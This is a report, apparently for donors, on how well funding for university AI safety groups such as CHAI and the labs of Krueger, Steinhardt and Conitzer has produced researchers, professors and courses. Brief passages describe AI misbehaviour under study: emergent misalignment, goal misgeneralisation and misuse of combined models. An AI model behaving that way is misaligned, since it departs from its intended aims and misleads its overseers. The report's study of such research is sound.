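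Both percentages may make the funded professors' results look better than they are, because CHAI doesn't list all their students. For example, Pieter Abbeel has been one of the centre's lead professors since its launch, but two of his doctoral students who submitted theses on robot learning this year aren't in its directory. To find out how many of his graduates work on safety, a donor would have to trace them all.

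Eight of the nineteen work at companies that build large AI models: four at Google DeepMind, three at OpenAI and one at Meta. Half of those eight clearly do safety research, slightly more than the two-fifths assumed earlier for graduates who go into industry.

Two graduates founded safety organisations. Gleave founded FAR AI, and Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety. The worked example doesn't account for founders, though they may add people to the field sooner than new professors do, because a safety organisation can hire and train researchers as soon as it has money. FAR AI already employs Gates, another CHAI graduate.

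### Which students could the centre have recruited?

Five of the nineteen graduates (Sadigh, Fisac, Hadfield-Menell, Shah and Gilbert) began their doctorates before 2016, so the centre can't have brought them to Berkeley. Dennis, Gates and Kurutach started in 2016, but they probably applied months before the launch grant, because American doctoral programmes usually take applications the previous winter. The first students who could have applied because of the centre arrived in 2017.

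Eight of the graduates are known to have started in 2017 or later. Milli and Hendrycks were the first of them to finish, in 2022, about six years after the launch grant. That is close to the timing in the worked example. Four of the eight (Gleave, Hendrycks, Toyer and Lauffer) clearly do safety research. Emmons would be a fifth if he also started after the launch.

If half of those four would have entered AI safety anyway, the centre has added two safety researchers through doctoral training so far. If *c* is 0.2, it has added fewer than one. The worked example gave 2.5 by the end of year 10 for a single professor, and CHAI began with eight. The comparison is a little unfair to CHAI, because some students still in its directory have probably finished and taken safety jobs, and several of its professors had only a few students there. Even so, a centre with eight professors clearly doesn't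 produce eight times the figure in the example.

Biographies give some clues about *c*. Shah started his doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs). He joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. CHAI gave him a place to work on it but doesn't seem to have persuaded him of its importance.

Other students were also interested before they arrived. In 2016, Filan studied whether an AI system would rewrite its own code to make its goals easier to reach. Rachel Freedman, whom the directory lists as a current student, helped found a discussion society on existential risk at Oxford. Gleave expected to find students like these in Krueger's lab at Cambridge.

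Toyer is a better example of someone the centre may have drawn into AI safety. As an undergraduate in Australia, he worked on recognising human poses in video, processing satellite data and automated planning. But undergraduates often work on whatever projects are available, so this is weak evidence about his plans.

A centre can also change what existing students work on. Hadfield-Menell's research turned towards AI safety while he was at Berkeley, but that had happened by 2016, when he and his advisers proposed assistance games. Russell and the other advisers probably deserve more credit for the change than the grant does. His case supports the idea that a professor can bring students into the subject, though Open Philanthropy's money didn't cause it here.

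CHAI also takes interns, who stay for months rather than years. At least three of them (Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein and Michelle Li) later became doctoral students there. Beth Barnes, one of the first interns in 2017, later founded METR. She had already helped start a student society at Cambridge concerned with the long-run future, so she was probably heading for the field anyway. Internships introduce people to safety research much sooner than doctorates do, but CHAI's also seem to attract people who are already committed.

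### Graduates who became professors

Four of the nineteen graduates are professors: Sadigh at Stanford, Fisac at Princeton, Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Bajcsy at Carnegie Mellon. That is about one in five, above the average of one in eight for computer science and close to the one in four suggested earlier for a strong university. Mohan and Bıyık also became professors after their time at the centre, but they earned their doctorates elsewhere.

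However, Sadigh, Fisac and Hadfield-Menell all started their doctorates by 2013, and none of the eight graduates known to have started in 2017 or later has become a professor. Eight people are too few to establish a trend, but a trend would have a plausible explanation. When Hadfield-Menell was a student, universities were among the few places to do safety research. Later students could also join safety teams at large companies or start their own organisations. If most graduates keep choosing these options, CHAI will supply the field with researchers but few professors to train more.

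The new professors' labs are only now old enough for doctoral students to graduate. If new professors admit students from their second year and those students take six years, as in the worked example, Fisac's first graduates would finish in 2027 and Hadfield-Menell's in 2028. Bajcsy had accepted her post by the spring of 2023, so if she started that autumn, her first graduates would finish in 2030. Some students will finish sooner, and one who joined Fisac in his first autumn and took five years could have finished in 2025.

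Undergraduates and master's students can move on sooner. Julian Yocum studied physics and AI at MIT, where Hadfield-Menell advised him. He started a doctorate at CHAI in Berkeley in 2024, within about three years of Hadfield-Menell's arrival at MIT. He now works on interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside AI models.

Sadigh's lab is older and has already produced a professor, Bıyık. He finished his doctorate under her at Stanford in 2022, spent a year as a postdoc with Russell and Anca Dragan, another of CHAI's lead professors, and then joined the University of Southern California. He studies how robots can learn from human feedback. Funders hope for this kind of chain, but Sadigh started her doctorate four years before the centre opened, and it is debatable whether Bıyık's work counts as AI safety research in the sense used here.

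### The centre in 2026

Russell still directs the centre, according to *Stuart Russell*, an undated profile by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Since 2022 he has also directed a Berkeley centre on ethics and science. He joined the Berkeley faculty after finishing his doctorate in 1986, so he had taught there for about thirty years when the launch grant arrived. A donor who funds someone so senior gets a strong reputation and an established lab, but shouldn't expect another thirty years of students. CHAI will eventually need a new leader, and no successor seems to have been named.

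The directory lists ten professors as the centre's main faculty, up from eight at the launch and nine in Russell's 2022 report. Two of the additions are Emma Pierson, who studies inequality and healthcare, and Serina Chang, who studies human behaviour and public health. Both do useful work, but they may not train many AI safety researchers.

The number of doctoral students has probably fallen since 2022, when Russell reported about 25. The directory lists 20, but three of them graduated this year, which leaves at most 17. Six of those started in 2019 or 2020, so some have probably left too. Only one student in the directory started in 2025, compared with three in 2024. The directory also lists seven research fellows, most of them postdocs, and three administrative staff, whereas the centre had a staff of five in 2022.

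CHAI's funding is less certain than at any time since its launch. The five-year grant from 2021 ends this year, and Russell's ten years of support from the Leverhulme Trust end at about the same time. Neither Coefficient Giving nor CHAI seems to have announced a renewal. The centre may still have some of the 2021 grant left, since Open Philanthropy revised the amount as late as 2024 and universities don't always spend multi-year gifts on schedule.

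Other donors have given far less. By June 2022 the centre had received nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and just over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, a group of grant-making funds, according to EA Forum. Together that was about a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy had given. Russell also received a senior fellowship from a philanthropic organisation in 2022, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell*. Some students have their own fellowships, including Cassidy Laidlaw, who has one from a Defense Department programme.

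Grants like these can support individual researchers, but they are unlikely to replace $2.4 million a year. Berkeley will keep paying its professors whether or not a donor renews the grant. Funding for the postdocs, staff and many of the student places is less secure, because the centre has relied mainly on gifts.

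## What have other university safety groups produced, and did their professors stay?

CHAI began with eight professors, so it could survive losing one. Many other university safety groups have a single professor, and their donors depend on that person to stay in university research and keep training students. Three such groups, at Cambridge, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, received large gifts between 2019 and 2022. One of their professors has since moved to another country, one now runs a nonprofit alongside his lab, and one has stayed.

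### David Krueger's lab at Cambridge

Besides the two donors already described, Open Philanthropy supported Krueger when he started at Cambridge in 2021. It recommended $250,000 over four years for his machine learning research and $140,050 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups, to spend on its work with him. If the Long-Term Future Fund recovered the $120,000 it had arranged to get back, the four gifts totaled about $1.47 million, two-thirds of it from Tallinn.

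That money doesn't pay for many students. In the same round as its grant to Krueger, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $250,000 to one student, Amon Elders, for a doctorate in Britain. At that price, Open Philanthropy's gift to Cambridge would have paid for one overseas student. British students cost less and can apply for more scholarships.

Krueger also needed computers. His group had about two graphics processors per student, spread across many small servers and workstations. A student in the group confirmed to Gleave that the shortage limited which experiments people could run and wasted their time. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund adds in its summary of the grant that none of the processors was state of the art.

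If a result depends on thirty training runs that each take one processor a day, a student with two processors waits fifteen days and a student with thirty waits one day. After a mistake, both have to start again. Students with few processors tend to choose small models and methods that need little computing, whether or not those are the best way to study the problem.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says the grant supported work that led to several publications "widely regarded as pioneering." The people who made the grant also made that judgement. They had hoped for a steady supply of new researchers, but they don't say in their summary how many students the lab trained or where those students went.

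Krueger left in 2024 for the University of Montreal and Mila, the Quebec AI institute where he had trained. Students who joined him in autumn 2021 and took the usual three or four years would have finished in 2024 or 2025. Those who started in 2022 or 2023 were probably still partway through their doctorates when he left. Such students can keep the same supervisor remotely, find a new one, or move too. Krueger had also spent part of 2023 as a research director at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

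Krueger continued to teach after his move. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists him as the principal supervisor of doctoral research at Montreal, and he also mentors people through MATS, according to MATS's *David Krueger*. He became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2025, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. These chairs are part of Canada's national AI strategy, so public money now supports a career that philanthropists helped to start.

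The AI Risk Mitigation Fund had also hoped that the lab would raise the profile of AI safety in Europe, and his departure set back that aim. In 2025 he also took on work outside research by founding Evitable, a nonprofit that informs and organises the public about the risks of AI. Evitable may do a great deal of good, but a donor who paid for a professor to train researchers was not paying for that work.

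### Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley

Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years (about $370,000 a year) for Steinhardt in December 2019, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. The money was for students working on robustness (keeping AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions), on learning what people value, and on combining the preferences of people who disagree.

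Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* notes that he had once worked for Open Philanthropy. The funder therefore had unusually good information about him, so his record is a poor guide to how well funders would pick professors they don't know.

Most students who chose Berkeley because of this grant won't have graduated yet. Applications for autumn 2020 closed around the time of the award, so the first students it could have attracted arrived in autumn 2021. If they take the median 5.7 years, they will finish in 2027.

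Steinhardt's best-known graduate is Dan Hendrycks, whom he supervised jointly with Dawn Song, another Berkeley professor. Hendrycks started before the grant and already appears among CHAI's graduates. ML Anthology's list of Steinhardt's papers, *Steinhardt, Jacob*, also includes a 2025 workshop paper with Anca Dragan and two CHAI students, Jessy Lin and Michelle Li. A donor who added up the students of every funded Berkeley group would count some people twice.

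In 2023 Steinhardt won a Schmidt Sciences fellowship to build AI systems that help people understand other AI systems. He later co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding and debugging AI systems. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* describes him as Transluce's chief executive and an associate professor at Berkeley, a rank that usually comes with tenure. He still runs a research group at Berkeley, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*.

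As chief executive of Transluce, Steinhardt has less time for students. If he would otherwise have admitted two students a year and now admits one, then under the assumptions used earlier his lab would add a quarter of a counterfactual researcher a year instead of half. Transluce could make up the difference by bringing one new person into AI safety every four years, which is a modest target for a research organisation. It may already be contributing through MATS, which lists Steinhardt and his colleague Neil Chowdhury as mentors who offer more than two hours of individual meetings a week.

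### Vincent Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) opened in autumn 2022, when Conitzer moved to Carnegie Mellon from Duke. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss organisation, gave $3 million and the Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. The $500,000 was the foundation's first major grant, according to its *Announcements*. The lab develops game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, for AI systems that have to deal with people and each other.

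Conitzer was already an established game theorist with a named chair at Duke when the gifts gave him a lab devoted to cooperation between AI systems. Because he was already training students, the donors' contribution depends on how far the gifts changed what those students study.

Two of the lab's doctoral students are Caspar Oesterheld and Emanuel Tewolde. Oesterheld is also the lab's assistant director, according to Future of Life Institute's *Caspar Oesterheld*, and works on preventing harm when AI systems with conflicting aims interact. Tewolde, who appears in Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, came to Carnegie Mellon with two degrees in mathematics and now lists AI safety among his interests. He is a plausible example of someone the lab drew into the subject, though his degrees don't show what else he had considered.

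Conitzer's longer record is better evidence of how many researchers a successful professor trains. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Vincent Conitzer* lists eight doctoral graduates since he earned his own doctorate in 2006. Seven graduated from Duke between 2009 and 2020. The eighth, Hanrui Zhang, graduated from Carnegie Mellon in 2023, about a year after the lab opened, so he must have begun his doctorate before then. Students who joined in autumn 2022 should finish around 2028.

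Eight graduates in seventeen years is about one every two years, the same rate as the average computer science professor in the national figures. But Conitzer is more accomplished than average. Duke promoted him directly from assistant to full professor in 2011, when he became its youngest full professor. The database relies partly on people sending in corrections, so it may be missing some of his students.

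Conitzer's graduates have trained five more PhDs, according to the same database, and all five studied under Lirong Xia, who graduated in 2011. That brings the total for Conitzer's first nineteen years as a professor to thirteen recorded doctorates across two generations. A donor can't tell in advance which students will go on to train others, or whether any will.

Carnegie Mellon University's page on Vincent Conitzer still lists him as the lab's director. He also has a post at Oxford, as he did before the move.

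### The closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Universities can also close a group whose researchers want to stay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and AI safety became one of its main subjects after 2010. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's researchers, writes in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the donation behind the 2018 grant was the largest Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received.

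The institute never spent a large part of that grant. The faculty had limited capacity to process appointments, and in 2020 it stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. Lead researchers and many younger ones left over the next few years. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg blames slow and rigid administration. In one example, staff had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it. He also says the institute was partly responsible, because it put too little effort into relations with the faculty and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages.

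This is an insider's account, and Sandberg warns that it isn't unbiased. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, also attributes the closure to decisions by the faculty, but it quotes Sandberg's history and the institute's own statement. The faculty may have had reasons that neither document gives.

The institute depended on its host more than a professor's lab does. It hired researchers for two or three years at a time and offered extensions to perhaps three in ten. Its staff worked on AI, biology and economics inside a philosophy faculty, and Sandberg found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines. Large gifts did not give the institute's researchers what a tenured professor in a computer science department has, which is a permanent job and colleagues who can judge the work.

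Its doctoral students could probably continue without it. The scholarships it began offering in 2018 went to students in departments across Oxford, from law to zoology, and those departments could supervise them. Its younger staff had less protection, because the hiring freeze closed off the jobs they might have moved into.

Much of the Future of Humanity Institute's work continued elsewhere. Its AI governance team, which had become its largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In its closing statement, the institute said it expected former staff to pursue the same questions at Oxford and elsewhere. Daniel Dewey, whom the institute hired as a safety researcher in 2012, later joined Open Philanthropy, where he investigated the grants to both Krueger and Steinhardt.

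The people who moved kept their training, but the unspent money did nothing for AI safety while it stayed at Oxford. A donor can reduce this risk by paying in instalments, or by giving part of the money to an outside charity that works with the group, as Open Philanthropy did for Krueger through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

### How much a departure costs

The worked example assumed that the professor stays for at least twenty years. We can instead assume a fixed chance *h*, at the end of each year, that the professor leaves university research for good and the department replaces them with someone in another specialty. Students already in the lab finish under other supervisors. The probability that the professor is still there to admit the cohort of year *k* is then (1 − *h*)^(*k* − 1).

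| Chance of leaving each year | Counterfactual researchers by year 20 | Person-years by year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| 5 per cent | 5.1 | 40.5 |
| 10 per cent | 3.6 | 31.8 |

A professor with a 5 per cent chance of leaving each year has only a 36 per cent chance of staying for twenty years. At that rate, the lab loses about a third of its counterfactual researchers and a little under a quarter of their person-years. The share of person-years lost is smaller because departures mostly remove later cohorts.

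The field loses much less when a professor changes universities than when one leaves permanently. If the professor moves at the end of year 4, skips one year of admissions and then resumes as before, the lab loses a single cohort, and the totals fall to 7 researchers and 47 person-years. Krueger's move looks more like this case than a permanent departure, as long as he keeps admitting students in Montreal. Cambridge loses everything his lab produces after the move, but a donor who wants more safety researchers has no strong reason to care which university trains them. With an endowed chair, by contrast, the money stays with the university when the professor leaves.

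Moves to AI companies are harder to assess. Companies can pay for far more computing, and a professor who leads a safety team there may achieve more than a university lab could. But companies don't award doctorates, so unless the professor keeps a university post and enough time for students, they will stop producing new graduates once their current students finish. The field then loses a teacher for little benefit if the company would otherwise have hired someone almost as good.

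The three professors are too few to estimate *h*. None has left university research altogether, but within seven years of the earliest grant, one had moved to another university and another had divided his time. Donors should probably treat thirty years of full-time training as the best case.

### Do academic incentives push students towards the wrong problems?

Even if a professor stays, the lab may work on the wrong things. Doctoral students do most of the research, and tenure doesn't protect them. They need publications to compete for research jobs, and machine learning conferences have several deadlines a year. A problem that yields a clear result in six months is therefore safer for a student than an important one that might yield nothing in three years.

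In its early years, the Future of Humanity Institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director. According to Sandberg, they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, and sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Professors from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, which limited whom it could hire. Large unrestricted gifts later gave the institute more freedom. Sandberg concluded that long-term funding with few conditions is worth more than a larger sum that is short-term and restricted.

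Gleave also noticed that few researchers write reviews that organise what others have found, though newcomers need them. He thought both universities and the major AI companies gave too little credit for this work. Moving students from a university to a company wouldn't solve that problem.

He also warned that research directions can be "sticky." A student may choose a narrow topic to get a first paper, become known for it, and receive job offers to continue working on it, so the incentives can shape a whole career and not just the doctorate.

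Defenders of university labs can reply that some safety problems suit these labs well. A student can make progress on some of these problems with mathematics or models small enough to train on a few processors. Universities can also study questions that no company needs answered this year, and academics can criticise commercial systems without working for a company that profits from them.

Conitzer's work is an example of the mathematical kind. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* is about cooperation between agents that can cheat a partner and then find a new one. It is listed among his 2024 papers in *Vincent Conitzer*, his entry in a database of computer science authors.

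Suppose two agents each earn 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while an agent that cheats a cooperative partner earns 5. If cheaters can switch partners freely, they earn 5 every round and cooperation collapses. Now suppose new partners always start with *k* rounds of non-cooperation, earning 1 each per round. An agent that cheats and switches partners as soon as it can then earns an average of (*k* + 5)/(*k* + 1) per round. With *k* = 1 that is 3, the same as a faithful partner earns once cooperation begins. With *k* = 2 it is about 2.3, so over a long enough period an agent earns more by staying faithful.

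This question could matter a great deal because AI agents could meet huge numbers of strangers online, and some may be able to return under a new identity. Answering it takes a few good theorists and hardly any computing power. Commercial AI teams have little reason to work on it until the problem affects their products.

Some of Krueger's recent work is on problems that researchers can study with small models. His entry in the same database, *David Krueger*, lists *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* among his 2025 papers. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an AI system learns an aim that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, if 99 of every 100 training mazes have the exit in the top right corner, a system that always heads for that corner succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Ordinary training therefore barely distinguishes it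 from a system that looks for the exit.

Regret is the gap between the best possible score and the score a system achieves. In the maze where the exit isn't in the corner, the corner-seeking system has a regret of 1, while the exit-seeking system has a regret of 0 in every maze. Minimax regret means choosing the system whose largest regret is smallest, so the rare maze determines the choice. It is difficult to find such cases in a world much more complicated than a maze, and we can't tell from small experiments how well the method will work there.

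Two more of Krueger's 2025 papers use simple formulas to read information from a model's internal activity. One is about how language models persuade people, and the other is about whether a model's activity reveals the order in which it learned things. The usual tool is a linear probe. Researchers record the model's activity as a list of numbers *x*, then find weights *w* and a constant *b* for which *w*·*x* + *b* predicts the property they are studying. A probe can show that the activity contains this information, but not that the model uses it. Training one takes little computing power, so probes suit a lab with few processors.

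Steinhardt's papers from 2025 and 2026 are closer to the concerns of AI companies. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, which he wrote with Erik Jones and Dragan, is about people who split a harmful task between several models, none of which would be dangerous alone. A company that tests only its own model could miss this, and has little incentive to study its competitors' models. Another of his papers explains how to build reliable tests of AI agents. Companies that advertise their scores on such tests aren't best placed to judge whether the tests are reliable.

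Most of these papers address recognisable safety problems. This is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that academic incentives lead safety labs to do ordinary machine learning and call it safety. The papers are weaker evidence against the claim that students avoid long projects, because nearly all are conference papers or preprints, and a list of finished papers leaves out any projects students rejected as too slow.

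Steinhardt's work on understanding AI systems is some evidence that a lab can divide a long problem into publishable pieces. His 2023 fellowship was for work on AI systems that explain other AI systems. In 2025 he and his colleagues published a method that uses AI agents to draw out specified behaviours from a language model. *LatentQA*, from 2026, is about training a language model to describe internal activity in plain English. But Chowdhury, from Transluce, co-wrote the 2025 paper, so the university lab doesn't deserve all the credit.

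Labs also drift from the subjects their donors had in mind. Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to Steinhardt at Berkeley named robustness, learning values and combining preferences, while his recent papers are mostly about understanding, testing and misusing language models. Academic fashion may have pulled him away from the original topics. But language models also became far more capable after 2019, and a researcher free to follow the most important risks could have made the same change. One of the grant's topics was also studied at Carnegie Mellon with other donors' money, where Conitzer co-wrote a 2024 paper on combining conflicting human feedback when training AI systems.

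## Do safety professors change what departments teach and reward?

The worked example counted only doctoral students. A professor's courses and influence on colleagues may also add researchers. Either effect could add more researchers than the professor's lab does, but is much harder to trace to a donor's money.

### Which universities teach AI safety?

University courses on AI safety are recent. The instructor of a graduate course in early 2024 believed it was the fifth time a major university had taught alignment as a regular course, according to *About This Course*. All but one of the earlier courses were less than six months old. In 2025 and 2026, at least six American universities taught AI safety or alignment for credit.

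Harvard's course is the best documented. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, first taught it in autumn 2025. According to Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Harvard and MIT students had to apply by submitting homework that reproduced a result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave on one narrow task starts to misbehave on others. Students later recreated a result from a published paper, then wrote their own research paper, usually in groups of two to four.

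*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg, reports that 274 people filled in an interest form and that the class had 69 students. The class size is 65 in the official evaluation by Harvard (2025).

Stanford's introductory course let students submit experiments, literature reviews or policy recommendations as final projects (Stanford, 2025). Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025) was an advanced seminar built around debates. Some students defended a research paper, others attacked it, and the class scored the paper before and after the debate.

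UMass Amherst offered *CS 690S* (2026) in the spring and is running it again this autumn, according to *Computer Science 690S* (2026). The course focuses on how AI systems can use demonstrations and stated preferences to learn what people want. The other two courses are UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025), whose students trained models with a tool donated by the AI company Thinking Machines, and UC Santa Barbara's *AI Alignment* (2026).

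| University | Instructor | Terms taught | Students | New instructor since it began? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Boaz Barak | Autumn 2025, autumn 2026 | 65 to 69 in 2025 | No |
| Stanford | Max Lamparth | Autumn 2024, autumn 2025 | — | No |
| Princeton | Peter Henderson | Spring 2025 | — | Unclear |
| UMass Amherst | Scott Niekum | Spring 2026, autumn 2026 | — | No |
| UC San Diego | Yu-Xiang Wang | Autumn 2025 | — | Unclear |
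| UC Santa Barbara | Galen Pogoncheff | Winter 2026 | — | Unclear |

Dashes mark missing figures. The table leaves out shorter courses and courses that cover safety alongside other subjects. For example, Oxford held a five-day course in October 2025 with Krueger as a guest tutor, according to Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025). UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 692PA* (2025) was a one-credit seminar that combined safety with privacy and security.

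One course can be a large part of what a department teaches about AI. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) cites a master's thesis that counted AI courses by hand at eighty research-intensive American universities and found that the most common number was three.

### Do the courses depend on safety professors?

None of the six courses is taught by Russell, Krueger, Steinhardt or Conitzer. Lamparth created Stanford's course while he was a postdoc. In early 2025 Stanford also had a new course on AI governance, taught mainly by Lamparth and Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate. It's harder to tell which of the other instructors had safety grants, but Stanford shows that a university can start a course without hiring a safety professor.

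Funded professors do influence these courses through their research. Princeton's reading list included papers by Russell, Steinhardt, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, and Fisac gave a guest lecture. But other researchers wrote most of the readings, so Henderson could have taught a similar course without the funded professors.

Donors can also pay for a course directly. Open Philanthropy offered grants for developing new courses and expected to give mid-career academics about $30,000 to $50,000 each. In 2023 it awarded the University of Utah $31,773 for Daniel Brown's course on human-AI alignment, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment*. Coefficient Giving still accepts applications to fund courses, according to CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026). One of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers offered, in a reply to Rinberg's post, to help other universities copy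 the Harvard course.

A professor's advantage is being able to repeat a course for decades, but none of the six courses is known to have continued under a new instructor. Stanford's may be the first to need one, because Stanford's profile *Max Lamparth* describes his postdoctoral posts in the past tense, although the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) still listed him as the course's instructor in February. The same document lists a separate AI safety seminar that professors take turns teaching, which should make it less dependent on any one of them.

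Harvard's course would be hard to hand over. Rinberg says he spent a lot of time on it and that its success depended on committed staff as well as a good professor. One student complained that a single teaching fellow had devised the assignments while the professor and the other fellows were "rather tuned–out." Rinberg expects later versions to take less work because the structure now exists. The teaching staff have also published the syllabus and lectures for others to reuse.

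### How many careers might a course change?

Suppose a professor teaches a course to 100 students every year, and 2 per cent of them later work on AI safety because of the course. The course would then add two people a year, four times as many as the lab in the worked example.

| Share whose careers the course changes | People added per year | People added by 20 yearly classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.1 | 2 |
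| 0.5 per cent | 0.5 | 10 |
| 2 per cent | 2 | 40 |
| 5 per cent | 5 | 100 |

At 0.5 per cent, the course adds people at the same rate as the lab. Below that, the lab matters more, and above it, the professor's main contribution may be teaching, which donors rarely mention when explaining their grants.

The 2 per cent is a guess that nobody seems to have tested, and it must count only students who weren't already heading for AI safety when they enrolled. The course doesn't complete anyone's training, and some of the people it persuades will need a doctorate. If one of them takes a lab place that another committed student would have had, the field may gain nobody.

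Harvard's selection process favoured students who were already interested in AI safety. One of them, Jay Chooi, writes in a post with Siwek and Wang that he was helping to run a student AI safety group when he enrolled. This year's class may be less committed. Second-year undergraduates and business students helped write the lecture notes published by Barak (2026).

Student feedback suggests that the first course had some influence. Of the 30 people who answered a question aimed at graduate students, 23 gave the course the top mark for pointing them towards a possible thesis topic or lab. In written comments, one student said they had "discovered a new research direction", another wanted more strongly to work on safety, and a third liked the course but couldn't say it had completely changed their research interests. Rinberg reports similarly mixed results from his own survey, which 21 students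 answered and ChatGPT summarised. Interest in safety research increased, especially among students early in their careers, while for others the course confirmed existing interests.

These are statements of intent from people who had just finished an enjoyable class. Following their careers would give better evidence, but one class is too small to settle the question. If the class changes each student's career with a probability of 2 per cent, there is a one in four chance that it changes nobody's career in a class of 69.

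Harvard could compare its students with the applicants who narrowly missed a seat, but the comparison would need a very large sample. Suppose 20 per cent of the rejected applicants go into AI safety and the course raises the share to 22 per cent among its students. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 6,500 people in each group, which is more than ninety Harvard classes.

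The effect would be easier to measure among less committed students. If 1 per cent would enter the field anyway and the course raises that to 3 per cent, about 770 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Some AI courses could supply that many students within two years. Stanford's Frontier Systems course had 500 places and a waiting list this spring, according to The Stanford Daily's *500 and counting* (2026). A few safety lectures in a course that size might also change more careers than a specialist seminar, although each student would be less likely to be persuaded.

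A donor should also ask whether the course would exist without the funded professor. If there is an even chance that someone else at the university would have taught it, the professor's expected contribution falls from two people a year to one.

### Russell's teaching and his textbook

Russell's 2022 progress report describes his best-documented safety course at Berkeley, which he taught to graduate students in spring 2020 with professors of economics and philosophy. The course mainly covered how a machine should make decisions on behalf of many people who want different things, a problem that computer scientists can't solve alone.

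One starting point for this problem is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under certain conditions, someone who chooses for a group should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities (numbers for how much each person values an outcome). For example, if two people have equal weights of one half and a plan is worth 6 to one and 2 to the other, the plan scores 4. CHAI's researchers extended the theorem to cover people who disagree about what is likely to happen.

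*EA syllabi and teaching materials* also lists a Berkeley course on the safety of artificial general intelligence in autumn 2018. This spring Will Fithian, a statistician, ran a graduate reading group there on interpreting AI models, according to UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026). It isn't clear whether Berkeley has offered a general AI safety course for credit in the past two years, so ten years of funding for CHAI may not have produced a permanent one.

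Russell's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, probably reaches far more students than any course he teaches. Earlier editions assumed that a machine's designers could give it a complete and correct objective. The fourth edition, which he and Peter Norvig published in 2020, drops that assumption and introduces CHAI's alternative, the assistance game. The change reaches students whose professors have no particular interest in safety, as long as those professors teach the new material.

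If 50,000 students a year read the book and it led one in 10,000 to switch to AI safety, it would add five people a year to the field. Both numbers are invented to illustrate how a tiny effect on a very large audience could add more people than several labs do. Open Philanthropy can claim only part of the credit, because Russell was already the book's co-author and worried about AI risk before the grant. The money may have given him more time and better material for the revision.

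### How could we tell whether a department's norms have changed?

CHAI's researchers set out to change what the field considers normal. They submitted most of their papers to selective mainstream conferences, and Russell believes this helped make AI safety respectable. That is plausible, but conference reviewers come from many universities, so their decisions are weak evidence of any one department's norms.

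A department's own decisions are better evidence, such as naming AI safety in an advertisement for a professorship or listing it among the research areas that doctoral applicants can choose. An advertisement is most informative when the university pays for the post, since a department may advertise almost any specialty if a donor covers the cost. Funders and labs don't seem to have published counts of these advertisements or listings, though someone could collect them from old advertisements and admissions pages.

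Accepted theses are easier to find but less useful as evidence. Berkeley has accepted theses from CHAI's students, but CHAI professors supervised them, and examiners mainly judge whether a thesis is good enough. It would be stronger evidence if professors outside the centre had started to supervise safety theses, because they would be giving the subject their own time and perhaps money they could have used for something else.

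There are a few examples of such professors, but outside money makes them harder to interpret. Three Stanford professors, who work on software verification, medicine and the history of technology, advised Lamparth on his research and teaching. But Open Philanthropy helps sponsor Stanford's safety centre, where Lamparth was a postdoc. At Johns Hopkins, a grant released Anqi Liu from some of her teaching so that she could prepare for AI safety work, according to Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins University — Course Buyouts*. The grant also paid for a safety retreat for Liu and her doctoral students. Here a donor paid a professor directly to explore the subject, rather than relying on a colleague's influence.

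Barak's course apparently counts towards some Harvard degrees, since 14 students ticked a concentration or department requirement as a reason for taking it in Harvard's evaluation. But the evaluation lists the course under the general heading "Topics in Foundations of ML," which suggests that Harvard could easily replace it with another topic if Barak stopped teaching it.

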